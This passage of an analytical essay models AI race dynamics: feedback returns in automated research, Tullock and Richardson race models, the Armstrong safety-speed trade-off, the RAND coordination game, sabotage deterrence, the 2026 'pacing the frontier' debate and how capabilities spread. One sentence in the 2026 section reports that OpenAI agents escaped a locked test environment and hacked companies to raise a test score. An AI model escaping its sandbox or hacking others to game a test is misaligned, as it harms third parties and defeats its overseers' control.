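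Forethought's case that *r* is above 1 rests mainly on data about image recognition, where Epoch AI compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers. The median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Early internal work at Epoch AI suggested that *r* was at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

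These numbers make acceleration more likely than not, but still quite uncertain. The range includes values below 1, and the number of researchers is a rough measure of research. In addition, the image-recognition data cover training efficiency, while the loop in Forethought's example depends on how efficiently copies run.

### The objection that experiments need chips

AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which already take up much of a developer's research compute. If the developer's compute is fixed, a million new researchers may spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

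A standard formula from economics helps to estimate how much this matters. Let the speed of research be proportional to

$$L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$$

where *L* is the amount of thinking the copies do, *K* is the amount of experimenting, and *α* is the importance of thinking, between 0 and 1. If only *L* grows, each doubling takes 2 to the power (1/*r* − *α*) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *αr* is greater than 1. With *r* at 1.4, *α* would have to be above 0.71. If thinking and experiments mattered equally, each doubling would take 16% longer than the last, and the first five would take 206 days instead of 105.

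The historical estimates of *r* may also be too high for this purpose. Researchers in image recognition had much more computing power in 2022 than in 2012. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to extra researchers probably came from extra chips.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that falls as fast as the compute needed to run a copy, *K* grows along with *L* on the same chips, and the condition for acceleration is again *r* > 1. Shorter training runs would also reduce the months developers wait for each new generation.

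The disagreement then depends on whether experiments on small models can show what will work on large ones. Reflection AI uses such experiments to choose its methods, which is some evidence that they can. But not every improvement carries over to larger models, and Berg and Ho's account of GPT-4.5 suggests that a big increase in size can cause unexpected problems. Developers probably still need some experiments near full size, and these will take a lot of compute if the models keep growing, even with better algorithms.

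Extra hardware helps in either case. Doubling a developer's chips doubles the number of copies and experiments it can run, so in this model the next improvement takes half as long. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some copies would duplicate each other's work.

There is little public evidence of acceleration so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, above the trend for reasoning models and five points ahead of the previous record. They mention that AI may be speeding up AI research but call the score "just one data point". A larger supply of chips could also explain the score.

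### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving AI is unlikely to keep accelerating until it is far more intelligent than humans. He thinks the opposite claim is extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence, and that its supporters haven't provided it. He points out that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field develops, that a process with many parts can speed up only as much as its slowest essential part allows, and that physical limits on energy and chips will eventually slow improvement.

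One of Thorstad's examples is weaker than it looks. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so ideas clearly became harder to find. But if density doubled every two years until 2014, it doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which makes *r* roughly 5. If chips had been able to design their own successors with returns like those, progress would have accelerated sharply.

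Thorstad argues more convincingly that greater efficiency may not bring a proportional gain in intelligence. In chess, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly constant number of points to a program's rating. If general ability works the same way, a 32-fold improvement in software adds only five equal steps, however quickly it arrives. A loop with *r* above 1 could then produce enormous numbers of copies without making any of them vastly smarter than a person. But ability in some fields may rise more steeply than in chess, and nobody has a good scale for measuring general intelligence.

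Thorstad's argument matters most for forecasts that extend over many doublings. In the first year after an apparently general system appears, even a slowing loop could change a great deal. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times better in ten months. If that improvement all went into efficiency, the same chips could run about 30 times as many copies. The need to run experiments could slow this considerably, and a developer whose progress was limited by experiments would have a strong reason to keep buying chips.

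## Predicting how rivals respond: models of a race

A developer that keeps buying chips gives its rivals a reason to buy more of their own. How many they buy depends on how much they value finishing first and how much they worry about the risks of hurrying. The simplest model leaves out those risks and treats the race as a contest decided by money.

### A contest decided by spending

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest that works like a lottery in which every dollar buys one ticket. If two companies spend *x*₁ and *x*₂ in pursuit of a prize worth *V*, the first company's expected profit is

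$$V\,\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}-x_1$$

The company keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar's worth of winning chances, which happens when

$$V\,\frac{x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2}=1$$

Two equal rivals spend the same amount, so each spends a quarter of the prize, *V*/4. If the prize is $400 billion, each spends $100 billion. If a demonstration of general intelligence raises the prize tenfold, to $4 trillion, each will want to spend $1 trillion.

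The extra spending doesn't improve either company's odds, which stay at 50%. Until factories can respond, it mostly raises the price of chips.

With *n* equal rivals competing for a prize worth *V*, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Five rivals would each spend 16% of the prize, or 80% in total. At that rate, AI capital spending of about $1 trillion a year would imply a prize of $1.25 trillion for each year of the race. This estimate is rough, because companies also buy chips for their existing customers. A tenfold rise would bring spending to $10 trillion a year, about 30% of US GDP, and lenders would stop funding the race long before it reached that level.

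Rivals may also disagree about what the prize is worth. If the first company values it at *V*₁ and the second at *V*₂, and each knows the other's view, the first spends

$$x_1=\frac{V_1^2\,V_2}{(V_1+V_2)^2}$$

If only the first company believes the demonstration, it values the prize at $4 trillion while the other still values it at $400 billion. The first company then spends $331 billion, and the doubter cuts its spending from $100 billion to $33 billion because it now expects to lose and has less at stake. Together they spend $364 billion, compared with $2 trillion if both believed. A demonstration therefore raises hardware spending most when it convinces a second rich buyer, as ChatGPT convinced Google.

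Tullock's lottery also assumes that spending a little more than a rival improves the odds only a little. If a small lead is likely to decide the race, each side spends more. In a common extension, each side's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power *d*, and two equal rivals each spend *dV*/4, where *V* is the value of the prize. When *d* is 2, together they spend the prize's full value, so neither expects to profit.

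### When purchases provoke more purchases

Companies don't usually decide once how much to spend on a race. They place an order, see what their rivals do, and place another. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who also studied the causes of war, described arms races of this kind with a pair of equations. Let *x* and *y* be the two rivals' stocks of chips:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=ky-ax+g,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=lx-by+h$$

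Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's stock, and *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own stock holds it back. The terms *g* and *h* cover reasons to buy that have nothing to do with the rival, such as serving customers. The stocks grow without limit if

$$kl>ab$$

Otherwise they level off. In an example with stocks measured in millions of H100e and time in years, *a* and *b* are 1 and *g* and *h* are 0.5. If *k* and *l* are both 0.5, each side settles at 1 million H100e. If a demonstration makes both sides more nervous and raises *k* and *l* to 0.8, each settles at 2.5 million. At 1.2, the stocks never level off and eventually grow by about 22% a year.

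The condition depends on the product of the two reactions, so one calm rival can prevent a runaway race. If *k* is 2 but *l* is only 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the race levels off, with the nervous side at 7.5 million H100e and the calm side at 3.5 million. The calm side has to accept less than half as much compute as its rival, which companies and governments are often unwilling to do.

These numbers would be hard to estimate from past purchases. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year, and the equations can reproduce that growth if *k* is about 1.4 higher than *a*. But they can also reproduce it with no reaction to rivals, if *g* rises as customers demand more. The equations also ignore limits on chip supply and assume each side responds only to what its rival has now. Anthropic signs contracts for compute it will use years later, so a rival that waited to see the chips would react too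 late. Richardson's condition is more useful for thinking about what would calm a race than for predicting next year's orders.

### Trading safety for speed

A developer that can't buy more chips can still move faster by cutting back on testing and other precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled that choice as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

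A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward that team. At zero enmity it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Consider first teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. It also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. These effects balance when

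$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions.

Now let each team know its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams take more risks, and a team with capability *x* chooses

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{e(n-1)+1}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If everybody knows everybody's capability, the safety of the leading team depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses Δ/*e*, again up to 1, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains enough by cutting its own precautions to overtake.

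The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case here. But when teams know only their own capability, the same change lowers the risk once *µ* is high enough. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

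Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions it would otherwise have kept. There are exceptions when *µ* and enmity are both low. For example, with two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues draw capabilities at random, so their model can't predict how much hardware anyone will buy. It does suggest that extra hardware makes the race safer if it goes to the leader. Suppose enmity is 1, everyone's capability is known and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If extra chips increase its lead to 0.5, the risk falls to 50%. Giving the same chips to the runner-up would narrow the lead and raise the risk.

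In an interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar case for keeping the United States ahead of China. He said a country with a two-year lead could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe, whereas evenly matched rivals would have no good options. That would use a quarter of the lead, but the leader in the model gives up all of it for safety at an enmity of 1, keeping only enough speed to match a rival that takes no precautions. The result also depends on the leader choosing to use its lead this way. A company could equally use extra chips to get further ahead.

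### When each side would stop if the other did

Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone is already racing. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organization RAND, models whether two countries could agree to slow down. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one with fewer precautions. The first to reach general AI gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. Both countries lose *c* if either accelerates.

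With *A* at 100, *B* at 40 and *x* at 0.3, one country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 70 | 58 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 82 − *c* | 70 − *c* |

If *c* is 10, accelerating pays better whatever the rival does (72 against 70, or 60 against 48). Both countries accelerate and get 60, although both would have got 70 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

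$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c$$

The left side, which is 12 here, is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back, before counting the cost. If *c* rises to 15, accelerating alone brings only 67, so each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. But if the other accelerates, accelerating too is still better, because it brings 55 rather than 43. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt. It fits a race in which each side would stop if the other did.

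In a coordination game, a country has to decide how far it trusts its rival. If *q* is the chance that the rival will hold back, the payoffs in the table imply that holding back is the better choice when

$$q>\frac{(0.5-x)(A-B)}{c}$$

With *c* at 15, a country has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will cooperate. If *c* were 48, the threshold would be 25%. If *c* is below 12, the ratio is above 1 and no amount of trust is enough, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A frightening accident could move the same two countries from one game to the other without changing how much they like each other.

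Hardware also affects this threshold. If a country can't get more chips by hurrying, accelerating barely raises its chance of coming first, so *x* is close to one half and restraint is easier. A large reserve of spare chips has the opposite effect.

The formula also helps with the puzzle about information. When rivals learn more about each other's capabilities, such as from a demonstration that a company is close behind, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model may have less room for caution. When they learn more about each other's conduct, such as from an inspection showing that a company has stopped a training run, *q* can rise and restraint becomes possible. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager as part of the research on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

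The simple version has one decision and one outcome. In a longer version, countries choose a pace in every round until somebody reaches general AI, and they earn money from weaker systems along the way. If each country has to commit to one pace throughout, mutual restraint holds when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\Big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\Big]<C-F$$

where *p* is the chance that a round ends without general AI, *C* is what each side earns per round when both hold back, and *F* is what a country earns per round by accelerating alone. With *c* at 15 and *p* at 0.9, restraint breaks down if accelerating alone brings in an extra third of a point per round, on a scale where coming first is worth 100. Companies that already earn billions from each new model could easily exceed that. Profits along the way can therefore keep a race going even when everyone thinks the final prize isn't worth the risk.

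Countries that can change pace each round may be able to protect a deal by threatening to accelerate forever if the other side cheats. The threat works only if they notice the cheating and the race lasts long enough for the punishment to hurt.

In the model, the cost *c* is the same whether one side accelerates or both do, so a country adds no danger by joining a rival that is already racing. If a second racer made disaster more likely, holding back would be more attractive than it is in the table. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which is doubtful for Washington and Beijing, or even for Anthropic and the White House.

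### Arms control and threats of sabotage

Some people who expected AI progress to accelerate sharply thought that competition between countries would defeat any attempt to regulate AI, as it had sometimes defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined where that comparison fails. Later work by Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that AI would be harder to control.

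The gain is larger because everyone is at risk while the technology is still being developed. A country that builds self-improving AI could cause an accident that harms everyone, or get so far ahead that its rivals can no longer deter it, whereas one more nuclear weapon doesn't greatly endanger a rival that has its own. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but if AI made research much faster, a lag of a few months might matter more than those four years did.

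Arms control is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, partly because AI research needs no rare materials. The threat of punishment protects a deal in RAND's longer game, but Shulman and Armstrong point out that a country that secretly got far enough ahead could withstand any later sanctions. The nuclear record is also a poor guide to how leaders would weigh an advantage against a global catastrophe. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere but calculated that this was extremely unlikely, so nobody had to give up the bomb because of it.

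A state that can't punish a rival after it gains dominance might try to stop it beforehand. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter each other from bidding for dominance by threatening to sabotage any such attempt, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating in the extreme to strikes on data centers. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

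A small calculation suggests when such a threat might work. Let *V* be what the leader gains by finishing its project, *K* the value of the hardware it would lose to sabotage, and *B* what it can expect if it holds back. The threat deters the leader if sabotage would stop the project with a probability of at least

$$\frac{V-B}{V+K}$$

A linked site of 1.4 million H100e, about the largest now planned, would cost $42 billion in chips at $30,000 each. If the prize is $400 billion and the leader gets nothing by holding back, the threat of sabotage deters it from building only if the sabotage is about 90% certain to succeed. For a prize of $4 trillion, the sabotage must be 99% certain to succeed. But if an agreement would give the leader half of the $400 billion anyway, 45% is enough. Threats of sabotage are therefore likely to work much better alongside an offer to share the benefits.

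The threat would also affect where companies put their chips. A large training run on one linked site is an easier target than copies spread across many sites. A developer that feared attack would pay to spread out its chips, which would slow training somewhat.

A rival also has to know when to strike, which is hard to judge when the project is secret. It may attack too early because of an impressive demonstration by a system that isn't general, or too late, after the parameters have been copied elsewhere. A threat that depends on this judgment could start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

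### Races in simulation games

Nobody has observed governments racing for general AI, but people have simulated such a race in games. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) summarize 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, which they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent, and try to develop AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine.

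Players competed for compute in most games. In around a third of the most recent games, this competition was the main reason China moved against Taiwan, and the Chinese military seized TSMC's factories, which set the American companies back significantly. Interruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made conflict more likely.

In quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to keep it from finishing, much as Hendrycks and colleagues would predict. But the prospect of an attack seldom seems to have made the leader hold back. In almost every game, the organizers offered the winning team a chance to delay deployment for safety reasons. No team took it, although many players knew the risks and had spent the game warning others about them.

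Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the organizers asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one important party cheated. The organizers came to think good outcomes often required an agreement that guaranteed each state's autonomy and values. This is consistent with the sabotage calculation, in which a leader is easier to deter if it has something to gain by holding back.

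These results are suggestive but weak evidence about real governments. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and the players were trying to win within an afternoon. A player who cheats on a treaty in the last round faces no voters or courts. The findings also rest on what three organizers remembered and agreed on afterwards. I am more inclined to trust the games on tactics that players discovered for themselves, such as stealing model parameters, than on how often a real race would end in war.

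### Rivals' conduct in 2026

Real companies behaved less like pure racers in 2026 than most of these models would suggest. SpaceX, for example, rents chips to Anthropic although it trains competing models. In a spending contest, a company should do that only if the rent is worth more than the winning chances it gives up. At the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay, a year's rent is about $37 billion. If the lease cost SpaceX five percentage points of its chance of winning, the deal would make sense only if it valued the prize at less than

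$$\frac{\$37.2\text{ billion}}{0.05}=\$744\text{ billion}$$

SpaceX may think the prize is smaller than this, or that the chips make little difference to its chances. Its right to cancel the lease also limits what it gives up. Cancelling soon after a demonstration would be a useful sign that it had decided to race.

Developers also began to ask for a slower race. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to improve their score on a security test. OpenAI paused training as a result, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) noted that it had 1,324 signatures by August 2, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

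The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The letter fits a coordination game better than the classic prisoner's dilemma Axios called it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it were certain that all the others had stopped, so proof of their restraint would be useless without penalties for cheating. In a coordination game, that proof may be nearly all that companies need in order to stop, and the signers were asking for tools that could help provide it.

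In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace.

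It is easy to endorse a slowdown, and Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The challenge is reasonable, and part of the answer is that a company that stops first in a coordination game loses out if the others carry on. Amodei also writes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

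In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry set its own speed at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. A leader gains more than its rivals from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions, which gives a follower good reason to distrust the offer. RAND's model leaves out this advantage because it treats both sides as equal.

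*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days, and according to Parekh it also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

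These steps are small, but Anthropic took them without waiting for its rivals. A strict prisoner's dilemma can't easily explain that unless the delay was only a very small disadvantage. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to think the company was giving up much.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six of the proposed legal waits would total 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because staff and older models can keep working on the next system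 while the new one waits.

Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its competitors toward better safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing toward superintelligence for this purpose also induces others to race toward it. In Richardson's terms, Anthropic's growth raises its rivals' stocks whatever its motives.

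The companies also disagree about what to limit. On the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, observed that Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman focused on how far it should go. Because of such differences, two companies can both prefer a deal to a race and still fail to agree on one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, had complained two weeks earlier that when people talk about pacing, "no one knows what that means."

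The government could set the terms for American companies, but it has shown little interest so far. Sacks dismissed the November plan as regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could hand China an edge. If Trump would keep accelerating even after China stopped, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the companies are in a different game. But his warning doesn't show that he would, because a president who would stop if China did, as in a coordination game, would say much the same thing if he expected China to cheat.

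The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to begin discussing a slower pace. The governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could slightly raise each side's confidence in the other, but it doesn't reveal how fast either country is training new models.

Amodei would not stop under all conditions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that Anthropic called in June for a coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow down. By November, Amodei considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Judging by the 2026 evidence, the leading American companies are probably in a coordination game over a modest slowdown. There is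 much less reason to think that each would stop if the others did.

This kind of slowdown does not necessarily reduce chip orders. During Anthropic's six-week delay, its chips can serve customers, and new ones will keep arriving. If its compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, the postponed training run can start with about 17% more compute than it would have had in November. Elon Musk responded favorably to the September proposal, yet SpaceX has looked for chips to rent so that it can use more of its own for training. A company that expected a lasting slowdown would have less reason to sign multiyear compute contracts, so a fall in new contracts would be stronger evidence of restraint than another public statement.

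## Estimating how fast the capability spreads

An agreement among the leading American companies would restrain only its signatories. Eventually a developer outside it would have an equally capable system, followed by smaller companies and perhaps, later, anyone with a good gaming computer. How long each takes depends on how they get the capability, since some routes require a large training cluster and others need only enough chips to run a copy.

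### Six routes and the hardware they require

| Route | Hardware the follower still needs |
|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | Chips for many experiments, then a full training cluster |
| Published methods | A full training cluster, with fewer experiments |
| Hiring the leader's staff | A full training cluster, with fewer experiments |
| Training on the leader's outputs | A training cluster, often a smaller one, and access to the leader's model |
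| Theft of the parameters | Enough chips to run the model |
| Release of the parameters | Enough chips to run the model |

A developer can learn which ideas work from a paper or a new employee, and so skip experiments that would have failed. But the developer still has to train the model, and Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model requires 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs.

Leading developers now publish much less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. They thought efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Chinese developers still publish many of their advances, according to Second Thoughts. American companies can therefore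 learn more from Chinese papers than Chinese companies can from American ones.

A follower can also collect many answers from a stronger model and train its own model on them. Second Thoughts suggests that Chinese developers appear to be doing this with American models, and that Chinese progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. DW (2026) reports that China's rapid progress has brought accusations of intellectual property theft. A leader that keeps its system entirely private prevents this kind of copying but gives up the revenue from selling access.

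A capability spreads fastest when the model's parameters are stolen or released, because the follower doesn't have to train anything. Barnett puts the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Newer models can be larger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, those parameters would need about 20 chips of the kind that serve Reflection AI's Beam, or five at half a byte each.

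The leader can at any time cut off customers who pay to use its system, whereas a developer can't take back parameters it has published.

### The access effect and the performance effect

For followers that train their own models, Pilz and colleagues describe how money turns into performance. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b*, which produces a model with performance *p*:

$$b=f_h(i),\qquad p=f_a(b)=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

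The function *f*ₕ depends on how much computing a dollar buys, and *f*ₐ depends on how good the training methods are. As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve over time, the cost of any given performance falls, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). Every actor, including the leader, also gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

Image recognition shows how large the access effect can be. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5, a drop of at least 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year.

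Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom increases their spending. At first nobody can train a model with a certain capability. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches it, then the company and finally the individual. But by the time the individual has it, the large developer has a much better model. A capability can therefore spread to almost everyone while the leader stays ahead.

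The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget would barely improve them. An apparently general system would probably reach ceilings in some jobs and not in others. Even a small advantage can be worth a lot in financial trading or a lawsuit, where one side gains by beating the other. The first company to reach a capability may also keep its customers after others catch up, because switching is inconvenient.

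In practice, leaders also increase their spending. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Small actors can rarely match such increases, so they fall further behind even as their own models improve.

### Turning falling costs into a lag

Suppose a capability costs the leader its whole training budget today, and that the cost then falls *g*-fold each year. An actor with 1/*B* of the leader's budget can afford it once the cost has fallen *B*-fold. That takes *t* years, where

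$$g^t=B,\qquad t=\frac{\ln B}{\ln g}$$

| Follower's budget | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of the leader's | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |
| 1/1,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 20 months |

These figures assume that the follower's budget stays the same. If it grows *s*-fold a year, the lag becomes

$$t=\frac{\ln B}{\ln g+\ln s}$$

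An actor that starts with a hundredth of the leader's budget and doubles it every year would need 2.6 years rather than 4.2 when *g* is 3.

The formula is less useful for close rivals. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If their training budgets had the same ratio, the formula would put Anthropic two to four months behind. Yet according to Second Thoughts, nearly all insiders at the time thought Anthropic was ahead in the areas that mattered. Between two companies of similar size, better ideas or management can easily outweigh a difference in compute.

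### How fast costs fall

The rate *g* combines cheaper chips with better methods. Chips improve fairly steadily, by about 1.3-fold a year in operations per dollar, so most of the uncertainty is about algorithmic efficiency. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Several of the main estimates are much closer to the lower end:

| What the researchers measured | Gain per year | Uncertainty range |
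|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Compute to reach a fixed performance on ImageNet | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Capability across many benchmarks, among models with the best methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |

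The first three rows are from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), with halving times converted to yearly rates. Bengio and colleagues give a similar range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study.

The last row is from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models on one capability scale. It uses families of models with the same training recipe to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. Any further gain must come from better methods, and the paper converts that gain into the extra compute an older recipe would have needed. If capability rises only slowly with compute, a modest gain from better methods converts to a huge amount of extra compute. A small error in the estimated rate can therefore change the result a lot, which helps explain a range as wide as 3 to 40.

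The estimates also cover different kinds of progress. Studies of pretraining leave out later gains from reinforcement learning, which benchmark scores include. Studies that follow each year's best methods should find faster progress than those that average over all models, many of which use older methods.

Scale may matter even more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older designs with newer ones at different sizes. At the performance level of a small model that takes 10¹⁵ operations to train, all the tested innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. But at 2023 budgets, switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would alone have reduced it by a factor of several hundred. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold from 2012 to 2023, of which only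 about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year, did not depend on scale.

If new methods save this much only in large training runs, the access effect is weaker for the smallest actors than the average rate suggests. At the extreme, an actor that benefited only from the 9% and from cheaper chips would need about 13 years to overcome a hundredfold difference in budget. For a company that can afford a large training run, 3-fold to 10-fold a year is a more sensible range. The 60-fold figure is possible, but a plan that depended on it would need better evidence.

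### Testing the formula on real models

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which got about the same score on Epoch AI's capability index. Moonshot caught up in less than seven months, but with 86 times less compute it should have needed 1.9 years if *g* was 10, or 4.1 years if *g* was 3.

Grok 4 may have been an inefficient model, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute for it as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower. Even at *g* = 10, the formula gives a lag of more than a year.

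Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but errors in them would explain the whole difference only if the figures were far too high. It seems more likely that Moonshot benefited from other developers' methods or outputs, and that benchmark scores make its model look closer to the leaders than it was. The formula therefore works best for an actor that has to work alone, and will often overestimate the lag when a follower can copy.

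### What the latest measurements show

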